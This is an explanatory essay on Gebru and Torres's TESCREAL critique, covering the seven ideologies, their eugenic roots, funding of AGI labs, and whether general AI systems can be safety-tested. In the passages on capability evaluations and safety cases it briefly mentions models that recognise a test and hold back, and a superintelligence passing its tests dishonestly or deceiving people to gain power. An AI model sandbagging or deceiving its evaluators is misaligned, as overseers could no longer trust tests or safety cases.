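# The TESCREAL critique: do AI safety advocates and accelerationists want the same future?

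## The acronym, its authors and the dispute over AI

TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all") is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined it in 2023 as a critical term for what they see as a single body of thought behind the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argue that all seven share a vision of a technological utopia, and that this vision unites apparent opponents: people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity and people who want it built as fast as possible.

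### The two authors

Gebru studies the harms that AI systems do to people now. She co-founded the nonprofit Black in AI and co-led Google's Ethical AI research team until December 2020. According to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023), Google fired her after she refused to withdraw an unpublished article on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2021 she founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR), which works on issues including the labour conditions of people who label and filter data for AI companies.

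Torres, who uses the pronoun "they", is a historian of ideas about human extinction and wrote *Human Extinction: A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation* (2023). They spent about a decade as a transhumanist, effective altruist and longtermist. At a July 2023 event of the online magazine Truthdig, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they gave three reasons for leaving these movements. They had begun to read scholars who were not white men, and the techno-utopian vision seemed poor by comparison. They had studied population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how to value the existence of future people, and thought the arguments for longtermism were weaker than they had hoped. They had also read about utopian movements that turned violent, many of which combined a vision of paradise with the belief that the ends justify the means.

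The collaboration began when Gebru approached Torres about a paper on how eugenics, the project of improving the human stock, had influenced the push for AGI. The draft kept stalling because nearly every person they wanted to discuss belonged to several movements, which they had to list each time. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, their usual example, was a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s, expected a singularity, worked closely with a leading cosmist, ran an institute that shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation, and helped to found longtermism. Torres proposed the acronym to avoid repeating the list.

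### AGI and the terms around it

AGI has no agreed definition, but it roughly means an AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as humans. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes a more commercial definition from the charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Gebru regards the vagueness as a fault in the whole enterprise. She told an audience at Stanford in February 2023 that engineers should build "well-scoped, well-defined systems" instead.

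Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the usual reasoning for how AGI might lead to superintelligence. A system with human-level ability could do AI research and build a system better than itself, which could build a better one again, and ability would climb quickly past the human range. Writers call this process an intelligence explosion. It would bring the singularity, a turning point after which people could no longer control or easily predict the course of AI.

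Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. It is a separate matter from ability, since a very able system could pursue the wrong aim very well. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half of that definition takes in futures where people survive, and a good deal hangs on what one thinks humanity's potential is. Torres reads the term as covering any event that would prevent a posthuman utopia. (A posthuman is a being, biological or digital, that descends from humans or that humans have made, but that differs fundamentally from humans as they are now.)

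### The seven ideologies

The letters roughly follow the order in which the movements appeared. Torres defined each movement in a June 2023 Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres called transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and described the next three movements as variations on it.

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed present human limits, including ageing and death. Globaia dates the word to 1957, when the biologist Julian Huxley took it up, and the modern movement to the late 1980s.
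- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. The philosopher Max More founded its Extropy Institute, and it flourished in the early 1990s around values such as "perpetual progress" and "self-transformation". It is now mostly defunct; Torres includes it because later movements inherited those values.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that the singularity is coming and will do much to bring about a far better world. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces the movement to the 1980s and 1990s, when people were struck by the exponential improvement of computer hardware. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote its best-known book in 2005.
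- Cosmism, in the modern form that Gebru and Torres mean, adds the remaking of the universe to the remaking of the human being. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel set it out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), which foresees people merging with technology, uploading their minds to computers and eventually engineering spacetime. The name goes back to Russian thinkers of the late 19th century. Torres also credits Goertzel with christening the term AGI, in 2007.
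- Rationalism here has little to do with Descartes. It is the outlook of a community that grew up around LessWrong, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and whose members try to reason and decide better, often by putting numbers on probabilities and outcomes.
- Effective altruism is a research field and social movement that uses "evidence and careful reasoning" to do the most good with given resources, in the definition by the philosopher William MacAskill that *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes. MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, launched it around 2009 to 2011. One of its early ideas was "earning to give": taking a well-paid job in order to donate the income.
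- Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. It grew out of effective altruism in the 2010s, largely through Bostrom and MacAskill, and got its name in 2017.

Longtermism comes in weaker and stronger versions. MacAskill's definition, "a key moral priority of our time", leaves room for other priorities. Torres usually describes a stronger version, in which the value of an action now depends almost entirely on its effects in the far future. The case for it starts from large numbers, such as Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold at least 10^58 people living in computer simulations. About 1.3 billion people live in multidimensional poverty today, so for each of them there are more than 10^48 possible future people. If everyone counts equally, even a tiny increase in the chance that these future people will exist outweighs almost anything one could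 do for the poor. AGI matters to longtermists of this kind because they think an aligned AGI would make this large future much more likely, while a misaligned one would rule it out.

In the same essay, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" both as a person who endorses most or all of the bundle and as anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies. The second definition covers many more people. Torres's examples are Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor whose exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022.

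### How the term spread

The acronym became public a year before the paper it came from. In January 2023 Torres opened a series for Truthdig, *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (2023), with an article about a racist email that Bostrom had sent to the extropian mailing list in 1996. In her Stanford talk in February, Gebru drew parallels between AGI, transhumanism and eugenics, but the student newspaper's report does not mention the acronym. Torres explained it in a Twitter thread in March, and Gebru began using it on social media. In May *The Washington Spectator* ran an article on TESCREAL and the *Financial Times* ran a column on it. Torres's long essay, published on 15 June, ended the Truthdig series.

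By then the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an AI investor and one of the term's targets, had put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Others disliked the term. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan questioned whether the label was informative. *Scientific American* published an essay using the term in December 2023, and a month later the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman explained it in the British magazine *Prospect* as a "compact intellectual history" of ideas that the AI community discusses.

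The paper, "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of First Monday edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. Its central claim, as summarized on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, is that the thinking behind much of the pursuit of AGI is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

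Torres has continued to develop the idea. In an interview quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), they call the movement "deeply intertwined with a pro-extinctionist outlook", meaning that it expects or wants posthumans to replace our species. A later encyclopedia entry by Torres, *TESCREAL*, distinguishes the approach from other criticism of AI. Most critics write about consequences, such as the energy that language models use, the theft of intellectual property or the spread of deepfakes, while Torres wants to explain why anyone started the race to build AGI.

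### Three camps, loosely

Safety advocates believe that advanced AI could cause catastrophe or extinction, and work to prevent it. Their critics call them "doomers". A sceptical essay for the Social Science Research Council describes the scenario safety advocates fear, in which a superintelligent system outsmarts people by deception, force or persuasion, gains enormous power, and destroys them. Yudkowsky, the most prominent pessimist, wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that an AGI built in anything like present circumstances would kill "literally everyone on Earth".

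Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. The best-known group calls itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. Andreessen, who also uses the accelerationist label, thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. He argues that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" because AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war (quoted in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025).

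A third group, which includes Gebru, is made up of AI ethics researchers who put present harms first. At the Truthdig event she spoke of Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output, one of whom said he lost his family because of the mental state that five months of the work left him in. She also described people whom the police accused of crimes after face recognition misidentified them, and artists whose work companies took as training data without consent. Many in this camp doubt that the other two groups are arguing about anything real. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) denies that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies, existing or imminent.

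Each of these camps is divided. Among safety advocates, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called in March 2023 for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky thought this far too little and called for an indefinite worldwide halt, with military strikes on data centres as a last resort. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. Some people who share the fear build the technology themselves. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, took hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruist donors and develops some of the most powerful models. Musk signed the pause letter and started his own AI company, xAI, in the same year. Gebru considers this consistent because, in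 her view, Musk sounds the alarm whenever somebody else controls the leading company.

Not every safety advocate comes from the seven movements. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning (the method behind current AI), began to warn of extinction in 2023, and Gebru says neither had belonged to these movements. She attributes their change of mind to contact with people who did, in Bengio's case the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Gebru herself calls trying to build AGI "an inherently unsafe practice". Many safety advocates could agree with that, though her reasons are mostly different from theirs.

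Torres thinks the dispute between safety advocates and accelerationists is much narrower than it sounds. At the Truthdig event, Torres said the two sides imagine the same future, in which people become digital, live forever and colonise space, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody first. Some outside observers also see a dispute within one group. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, compares it to a religious schism. *Making AI Inevitable* groups together all the experts who expect AGI soon because they share assumptions about technology and history that sceptics reject, even though they disagree about when AGI will come, how, and whether it will be a blessing.

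Several leading safety advocates have written that they want superintelligence built eventually, once somebody knows how to do it safely, which is evidence for Torres's reading. Accelerationists want it built now. How deep is a disagreement about when to build superintelligence if both camps want it built?

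## The argument of the 2024 paper, premise by premise

The claim that safety advocates and accelerationists want the same future is one step in a longer argument that Gebru and Torres set out in full in their 2024 paper. They start by asking why more organisations than before are trying to build AGI, when earlier attempts mostly failed and, in their view, did real harm. They look for the answer in the ideologies that drive the attempt rather than in misguided optimism. Anuja Jaiswal (2025), who summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes three kinds of evidence in it: the writings of leading figures in the AGI movement, investigative reporting on projects and the money that connects organisations, and scholarship on the history of eugenics and transhumanism.

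The argument has six steps:

1. The seven ideologies descend from twentieth-century eugenics.
2. They overlap enough in people, institutions, money and values to count as one bundle.
3. The bundle motivates much of the effort to build AGI.
4. Its optimists and its pessimists seek the same utopia.
5. AGI is an "unscoped" system, meaning one with no defined task, and nobody can test such a system for safety.
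6. Researchers should therefore build systems for defined tasks.

The paper's final recommendation rests almost entirely on the claim about testing. The first four steps are history and sociology. A reader could reject all four and still think that nobody should build a machine that can't be tested, or accept them and still think AGI is a good idea despite its disreputable origins. Gebru and Torres argue that the "quest to create a superior being akin to a machine-god" led companies to build the unscoped systems that people use today, which connects the history to the claim about testing.

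### Eugenics, overlap and money

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton, who argued in 1869 that people inherit their abilities and who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer or none. Between 1909 and 1979 California forcibly sterilised people it deemed unfit, and Nazi Germany used the programme as a template. The second wave came late in the twentieth century, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change human traits within a single generation rather than through slow selective breeding. People often call it "liberal eugenics" because its supporters leave the decision to individuals. Torres argued in Truthdig that in practice it would restrict freedom too.

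Transhumanism connects the two waves of eugenics. Julian Huxley wrote in 1957 that the human species could "transcend itself", and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres say all seven ideologies share a common genealogy, because the other six descend from transhumanism or grew up in close contact with it. Gebru had expected transhumanism's influence on AGI to be subtle and roundabout, but she came to think it was direct when she read the first book on AGI, which Ben Goertzel co-edited in 2007 with the stated aim of creating "transhuman AGI".

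The paper also offers evidence that old attitudes survived in the later movements. Globaia's section-by-section guide to the paper gives several examples. Leading extropians ranked races by intelligence on their mailing list in 1996. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will outbreed cleverer ones. The Centre for Effective Altruism tried out a metric called PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value"), which scored people partly by IQ. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, a candidate with an IQ of 100 would have lost points. These examples differ in weight, because the emails show what some people thought in 1996, whereas a central organisation considered using the metric on its own community. Critics dispute whether any of this makes the later movements eugenic.

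The paper gives four grounds for treating the seven ideologies as one bundle: shared roots and communities that still overlap, a shared eschatology (a doctrine about the final fate of humanity), shared discriminatory attitudes, and shared influence, which keeps producing new variants. The reasons Torres and Gebru gave in 2023 were looser. At the Truthdig event, Torres said that many of the ideologies had grown out of earlier ones and kept some of their features, and that an acronym avoided having to list them all. Gebru added that members go to the same conferences and join each other's movements. She also saw in all the ideologies a habit of maximising some quantity, such as happiness. Torres agreed that utilitarianism, the ethical theory behind this habit, had been hugely influential, but pointed out that one can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being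 a utilitarian.

The four grounds in the 2024 paper do not include convenience or maximising. Dropping convenience was wise, because an abbreviation can be convenient without referring to a real movement. The 2024 grounds are claims about the world, so historians can check them.

The paper uses funding as evidence both that the bundle is one thing and that it drives the AGI race. The billionaire investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thiel, Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were early investors in DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 to build AGI. Hassabis won Thiel's backing at Thiel's California mansion after that year's Singularity Summit. Legg had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence"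 for the title of Goertzel's book.

The next companies followed the same pattern. Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI at its founding in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, added $30 million in 2017. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from Bankman-Fried's companies. Globaia's ledger lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose executive director advises xAI.

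These payments show that people close to the seven movements founded and financed the leading AGI companies, but not why they did so, since an investor can believe in the singularity and also expect a good return. The 2024 paper argues that the ideologies drive the race. Torres makes a stronger claim in the later encyclopedia entry, writing that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia", which allows for few other motives.

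### Utopia and apocalypse

Gebru and Torres call the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse two sides of the same coin, and their evidence is that the same people and organisations describe both. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the "default outcome" of a misaligned AGI would be "doom", but that people should still build an aligned one. When OpenAI announced a team in 2023 to work on aligning superintelligence, it warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. It continued to build more powerful models. Altman has promised "unlimited intelligence and energy" by the end of the decade.

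On this reading, fear of AGI makes people want the right people to build it, and they usually include themselves. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety that takes up the TESCREAL argument, makes the stronger claim that the threat of apocalypse "animates their quest to develop it first", despite any temporary calls to stop. Torres writes of effective accelerationists and effective altruists, in a sentence that DAIR quotes, that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical".

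There are two claims here: that pessimists hope for the same posthuman future as optimists, and that they will help to build AGI to reach it. Either could be true without the other. Bostrom's book fits both, but Yudkowsky fits the second badly, since he would rather see governments bomb data centres than let anyone build AGI soon.

### A claim about ideologies

Gebru and Torres write that the TESCREAL ideologies "drive the AGI race even though not everyone associated with the goal" subscribes to them. They accept that many researchers may not notice how close they are to TESCREAL communities. In its notes on the paper, Globaia adds that people associated with one of the ideologies need not believe all of it.

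The claim concerns the people who set the goals and pay for the work, so an engineer who joined OpenAI for the salary is not a counterexample. Similarly, a university founded by missionaries may employ chemistry lecturers who aren't devout, but the missionaries' faith may still help explain why it has a chapel. To test the claim, one has to ask whether AGI would have become the goal without the ideologies. The answer would not show what a particular safety advocate wants, which has to be judged from that person's writing and actions.

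Claims about the ideologies are easy to confuse with claims about individuals, because most of the evidence about the ideologies consists of facts about named people, such as who funded whom and who posted what on which mailing list. Torres's looser definition of a "TESCREAList", which includes anyone linked to more than one of the movements, makes them even easier to confuse. A programmer who reads LessWrong and gives a tenth of her income to an effective altruist charity for malaria nets would count as a TESCREAList, even if she thinks mind uploading is nonsense.

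Gebru and Torres's complaint about testing applies to current systems, which they call "non-AGI". Companies advertise these systems as steps towards a machine that can do anything, and in their view the systems already have the defect that would make such a machine unsafe. Gebru and Torres do not reject AI as such or say that AGI exists.

### What it takes to test a system

An engineer tests a product by comparing it with a description of what it should do. Wise and Wise (1994) define certification as declaring a product appropriate for a particular task because it meets or exceeds targets set beforehand, so a product cannot be certified without a task and targets.

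The makers of a program that looks for tumours in lung scans can write down which patients it is for, which scanners it works with, what counts as a tumour and how many tumours it may miss. If they allow it to miss 5%, they can test it on scans from hospitals that supplied none of the training data, using biopsies to establish which patients have cancer. If the program missed 5% of tumours, its chance of finding all n tumours in the test would be 0.95^n, which falls below 5% when n reaches 59. So if it finds 59 out of 59, its makers can be 95% confident that it misses less than 5% of tumours. They then measure false alarms in a similar way on healthy patients, and repeat both counts by age, sex and type of scanner, in case the program works badly for some group of patients despite a good average.

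The hard part is writing the specification, and the arithmetic is easy once that is done. The specification fixes a population of cases (call it D), a rule for deciding whether an output is wrong, and a limit on how often the output may be wrong. The result from the 59 scans applies to next year's patients only if those patients also come from D. If a hospital uses the program on children, who are not in D, the test result no longer applies.

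Nobody can write down D for a system that people may ask anything, because users will bring tax returns, rashes, poems and plans for a bridge in proportions that no one knows in advance and that change every month. There is also no single rule for what counts as an error. A biopsy can settle whether a shadow is a tumour, but nothing comparable settles whether a eulogy is good or whether a chatbot should have answered a lonely teenager differently. The tolerable error rate depends on the use, because a mistake in a film recommendation hardly matters but one in a drug dose could kill someone. High average scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) do not solve these problems, because a system can score well on average and still fail regularly on one sort of question.

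The paper's example is Galactica, a language model that Meta released as a public demo in November 2022. Meta advertised that it could "summarize academic papers, solve math problems", and more. Nobody can test a claim as open-ended as "and more". According to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022), users who set out to break the model found that it produced realistic nonsense, and Meta took it offline within days. Globaia mentions authoritative-sounding falsehoods on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism.

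Galactica is mixed evidence for the premise. Summarising papers is a fairly well-defined task, and a model built only for that could have made things up too. People also found the faults quickly, which they could not have done if testing were impossible. The episode does show that the public did the testing, after release. Models have improved enormously since 2022, but the argument about specifications never depended on their being bad, since even an excellent general model has no defined task.

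The premise is best read as a claim about systems that are general and also lack a definition of correct behaviour, which covers today's chatbots and any AGI built along similar lines. A computer processor is general too, in that it can run any program, but engineers still test it thoroughly because its makers define the correct result of every instruction. The makers of a language model first train it to predict text and then adjust it towards answers that people or other models rate highly, and neither step defines the correct answer in every case.

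### Capability evaluations and safety cases

Many safety researchers would accept that nobody can test a general model against everything people might do with it. They test for particular dangers instead. In a capability evaluation, testers choose a serious harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or the making of a dangerous pathogen, and identify the tasks someone would have to complete to cause it. They then give the model those tasks, along with tools, coaching and many attempts. If it fails by a wide margin, it probably cannot cause that harm, whatever users ask of it. This method gives testers a specification of the danger, even though the model's job remains undefined.

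This is a good answer to the claim that tests can reveal nothing about the safety of a general system. But testers can only look for harms that somebody has thought of. A model may also fail a test because the testers did not try hard enough to draw out its abilities, or because it recognised the test and held back. Many harms require no rare ability. Gebru and Torres cite the case of a man in Belgium who reportedly died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him, and no test of skill at hacking or biology would have caught that. The method also works only as long as models fail the tests. Once a model can carry out the attack, its makers need another reason to think it is safe.

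A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Nuclear operators have long had to produce them for regulators. For an AI model, the main claim might be that people who use it through a certain website will not be able to carry out a major cyberattack with its help. The company then divides this claim into parts that it can support separately. It might argue that the model lacks the skill or that, if the model has it, filters block dangerous requests and staff monitor for the rest. It might also have evidence that the model would refuse even if nothing blocked the request. Monitoring and limits on access are attractive because they can reduce harm even if the model is misaligned.

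Safety cases weaken the premise, but they also support a good deal of it. A safety case's main claim covers one model, offered in one way, to certain users, and one kind of harm. The company sets these limits because the model itself has no such scope. If the company later connects the model to people's email and bank accounts, it needs a new safety case. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can run the model without the filters, and an argument that relied on them no longer holds. It seems right to me that, with present methods, nobody can show that such a system is safe for whatever people may do with it, and a good many safety researchers would say the same. The claim that nobody can test such a system for safety is too strong.

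These methods are much less useful for a superintelligence. Nobody could argue that it lacked the skill, and the people testing its safeguards would be less able than the system they were trying to contain. Many safety advocates give this as a reason to stop. That brings them close to Gebru, but they fear that such a machine would pass its tests dishonestly, while she doubts that anyone could write the tests. The premise also bears on conditional bans, which would forbid superintelligence until stated conditions hold, an obvious one being good evidence that it would be safe. If Gebru and Torres are right in the strong sense, nobody could ever verify that condition, and the ban would never end. Anyone who proposes such a ban has to believe that a convincing safety case for superintelligence is possible, at least in principle.

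### Systems for defined tasks

The paper ends with advice Gebru had already given at Stanford, to build well-scoped systems instead of AGI. Globaia's examples are a program that detects a crop disease and one that translates a particular language. The paper also describes Lesan AI, a startup that translates Ethiopian languages. Investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the evidence in 2023 was that the large models handled those languages poorly.

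A defined task does not make a system safe. Two of Gebru's own examples at the Truthdig event were narrow systems. Face recognition led to false accusations of crime, and software for detecting text written by ChatGPT led to false accusations of cheating. OpenAI quietly withdrew its own detector. Because the detector had a defined task, people could measure how badly it performed. But defining a task does not ensure that anyone measures performance before release, or that the task is worth doing.

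Gebru also prefers narrow systems for a reason unrelated to testing. Speaking at Stanford about companies that want one model for everything, she asked, as The Stanford Daily reported, "even if they could, is that really what we want?" Jaiswal makes the related point in her summary that war, hunger and climate change do not persist simply because people lack intelligence, and that solving them will take cooperation and systemic change. If so, even a perfectly safe AGI might deliver much less of the utopia than its builders expect.

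*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru and Torres and also recommends more specific research goals, but its argument does not depend on Galton's eugenics or the extropians.

General models complicate the recommendation, because they may do many defined jobs better than purpose-built programs. A company could take a general model, restrict it to reading lung scans and test it on the same 59 tumours. The argument about testing gives no reason to reject that product, which has a population of cases, a rule for errors and a limit. Gebru and Torres would still object to the underlying model, because training it uses a great deal of energy and requires datasets so large that its makers are unlikely to document or understand them. Those objections are about how general models are built, so they need to be justified separately from the argument about testing.

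## Whether the seven ideologies are one movement with roots in eugenics

The first two steps of the 2024 argument are that the seven ideologies descend from eugenics and that they form one bundle. Either claim could be true without the other. French and Romanian both come from Latin but are separate languages, and a close-knit movement can draw its ideas from many places. The evidence for descent is mostly old books and emails, while the evidence for unity is about what people do and believe now.

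### From Huxley to the Extropians

The line of descent starts with Julian Huxley. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, writes that in February 1951 Huxley sketched what he called a new religion for the future and named it transhumanism. He used the sketch in a lecture that year and in a collection of essays in 1957. Globaia says Huxley developed the idea while he was president of the British Eugenics Society, but he did not become president until 1959.

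The correction does not help transhumanists much, because Huxley was a eugenicist before and after 1951. He gave the society's Galton Lecture in 1936. According to the online magazine Seen & Unseen, he said at a 1962 symposium that "our present civilization is becoming dysgenic", meaning that its genetic quality was declining, and called for new techniques of human reproduction to reverse the trend. His eugenics fit well with his transhumanism, since in both he wanted people to take charge of their own evolution.

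Huxley's idea also drew on his other interests. He was one of the founders of modern evolutionary theory and the first director-general of UNESCO, and in 1935 he co-wrote a book attacking Nazi race doctrine. Dunér traces transhumanism to evolutionary thought after Darwin, to experimental biology and medicine, and to the loss of religious certainty that Darwinism helped cause. She treats eugenics as one of several influences.

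The next link, from Huxley to the modern movement, is the weakest, because it rests mainly on a shared word and a shared ambition. The modern movement took shape between the 1970s and the 1990s, and its members seldom discuss Huxley at length. Dunér says that a few academics have pointed to a connection and that the history of transhumanism is "contested". She looks for continuity in a way of thinking, which is a looser connection than teachers passing ideas to pupils. Personal continuity is easy to trace from 1988, when Max More co-founded the Extropy Institute. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

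### Bostrom's email and his apology

Torres's case rests partly on Huxley and partly on the claim that the old eugenicists' attitudes survived among the Extropians and their successors. Torres's best-known evidence for that claim is an email.

In 1996 Bostrom was a 23-year-old graduate student at the London School of Economics. In a discussion on the Extropian mailing list about offensive ways of speaking, his example was a sentence saying that Black people are "more stupid" than white people, and he wrote that he thought it was true. He denied disliking Black people, but said that most readers would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, which he spelled out with a racial slur, so such bluntness might be a poor strategy outside the list. Torres recounts in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* that they came across the email in 2022 and wrote to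 the people in the thread, one of whom confirmed that it was genuine.

Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the archive and published *Apology for an Old Email* first, on 9 January 2023. He repudiated the message completely and said he had apologised for it within 24 hours of sending it. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care leads to disparities, sometimes including in cognitive capacity. He took no position on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, saying that this was not his area of expertise. He wrote that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but that he favoured wide parental choice over genetic screening, including for some enhancements. He later added that Oxford University had investigated and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology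 sincere.

Torres thought the apology was mostly about public relations. Bostrom had withdrawn the slur but not the claim about intelligence, and Torres concluded that he probably still believed it. Some effective altruists had a similar reaction. *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the passage about genetics sounded like a "dog-whistle". Bostrom could have retracted the claim in one sentence. Declining to give an opinion is different from holding the offensive one, and many people have no view on population genetics, but few of them are apologising for having asserted the claim.

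The email is weaker evidence of eugenics than of racism. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell noted that it does not appear to mention eugenics. Bostrom's published work is more relevant, especially the 2002 paper that lists "dysgenic pressures" among existential risks. Torres quotes its suggestion that humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". In the same passage, Bostrom went on to say that IQ scores had been rising for a century, and that natural selection is so slow that other developments would make the problem moot. Read alone, the quotation makes him seem far more worried than he was. But he returned to the subject in a 2017 chapter, where he and Anders Sandberg wrote that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies and cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. According to Torres, one of these compared the test scores and family sizes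 of white and nonwhite people.

### State coercion and parental choice

Transhumanists usually reply that their goals differ from those of the eugenicists. First-wave eugenicists' attempts to stop "unfit" people from having children led to terrible crimes. California sterilised about 20,000 people against their will, and the Nazis more than 400,000, according to Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*.

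A couple with five embryos from fertility treatment might choose the one with the lowest predicted risk of heart disease. This doesn't stop anyone from having children. The couple are thinking of their own child rather than the national stock, and their neighbours can choose differently or not at all. The World Transhumanist Association relied on the contrast between such choices and earlier eugenics programmes. Its FAQ, most of which Bostrom wrote, condemned the coercion in those programmes and rejected their "racialist and classist assumptions".

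The critics think the difference is too small, partly because many free choices can add up to the result a state programme would have aimed for. Suppose most parents who can afford it select embryos for higher predicted IQ. Schools and employers get used to the results, and a couple who would rather not select now have to worry that their child will fall behind. Nobody has ordered them to select, but refusing has become harder. Torres predicts that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, societies would become more uniform, less free and more unequal.

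Another reason concerns the standard of improvement. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's page *Eugenics and AI* identifies eugenic thinking with the assumption that human life should move towards a single "better" form. In *TESCREALism*, an interview with Sirius (2023), Torres similarly asked what criteria anyone would use to decide that a modification is an improvement. They cited disability scholars who argue that people are disabled largely by a society that fails to accommodate them. Some of these scholars are disabled themselves and would not want to change. Torres does not oppose all genetic intervention. They told Sirius that altering the germline (the genes people pass on) to prevent horrific diseases could be permissible in some circumstances, but that their main fear was that it would lead to enhancement. Bostrom doubts that there is a clear line between therapy and enhancement, but he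 and Torres disagree about which side of the debate should worry if the line is blurred.

The critics also point out that people in these circles have sometimes gone beyond voluntary choice. Truthdig mentions that the philosopher Julian Savulescu, a co-author of Sandberg's, once argued that "moral bioenhancement" should be mandatory. When someone asked Yudkowsky in 2012 to design a eugenics programme and be creative, he suggested a tax or benefit for each child, based on the child's likely cost or contribution to society. He was answering a hypothetical question, not campaigning for the scheme. Still, only a state could run it, and it would value children by their usefulness to others.

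The critics are right that calling a practice voluntary does not settle whether it is eugenics. But California's sterilisations took away women's ability to have children, which embryo screening does not do, and anyone who uses one word for both should acknowledge the difference each time. The charge of eugenics is strongest against writers who judge success by a population's average intelligence, because Galton used that measure too. It is weak against someone who only wants to live to 150. It is hard to see how it applies to someone whose effective altruism consists of paying for malaria nets, since most of the nets go to poor children in Africa, whom a first-wave eugenicist would not have been trying to save.

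### What an idea's origin can show

The genetic fallacy, which has nothing to do with genes, is the mistake of judging a claim true or false because of its origin. Galton named eugenics, but he also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, partly to study heredity. Researchers now use both to measure whether an algorithm discriminates against Black defendants or loan applicants, and it would be a genetic fallacy to call their results wrong because of Galton's motives.

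An idea's origin can nevertheless be evidence about what the idea contains now. A doctor asks about family history because a patient whose parents both had a disease is more likely to have it. That history hardly matters after a negative result from a very accurate test, but it still matters if the test is unreliable. Similarly, learning that a doctrine has a eugenic origin makes it more likely that the doctrine is eugenic today, but the origin adds nothing once what the doctrine's supporters now write and do is clear enough to settle the question.

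Transhumanism's roots in eugenics give a historian good reason to be suspicious when a transhumanist uses an ambiguous phrase such as "improving humanity" or a loaded one such as "dysgenic". Origins are less useful for judging longtermism, because longtermists have published their reasoning in detail. The argument from the number of future people may be a bad one, but readers can judge it by examining its premises, and it would be no better if Huxley had campaigned against eugenics. Origins also matter when people hold a belief only because they inherited it, but this is uncommon among philosophers who write long papers defending their beliefs.

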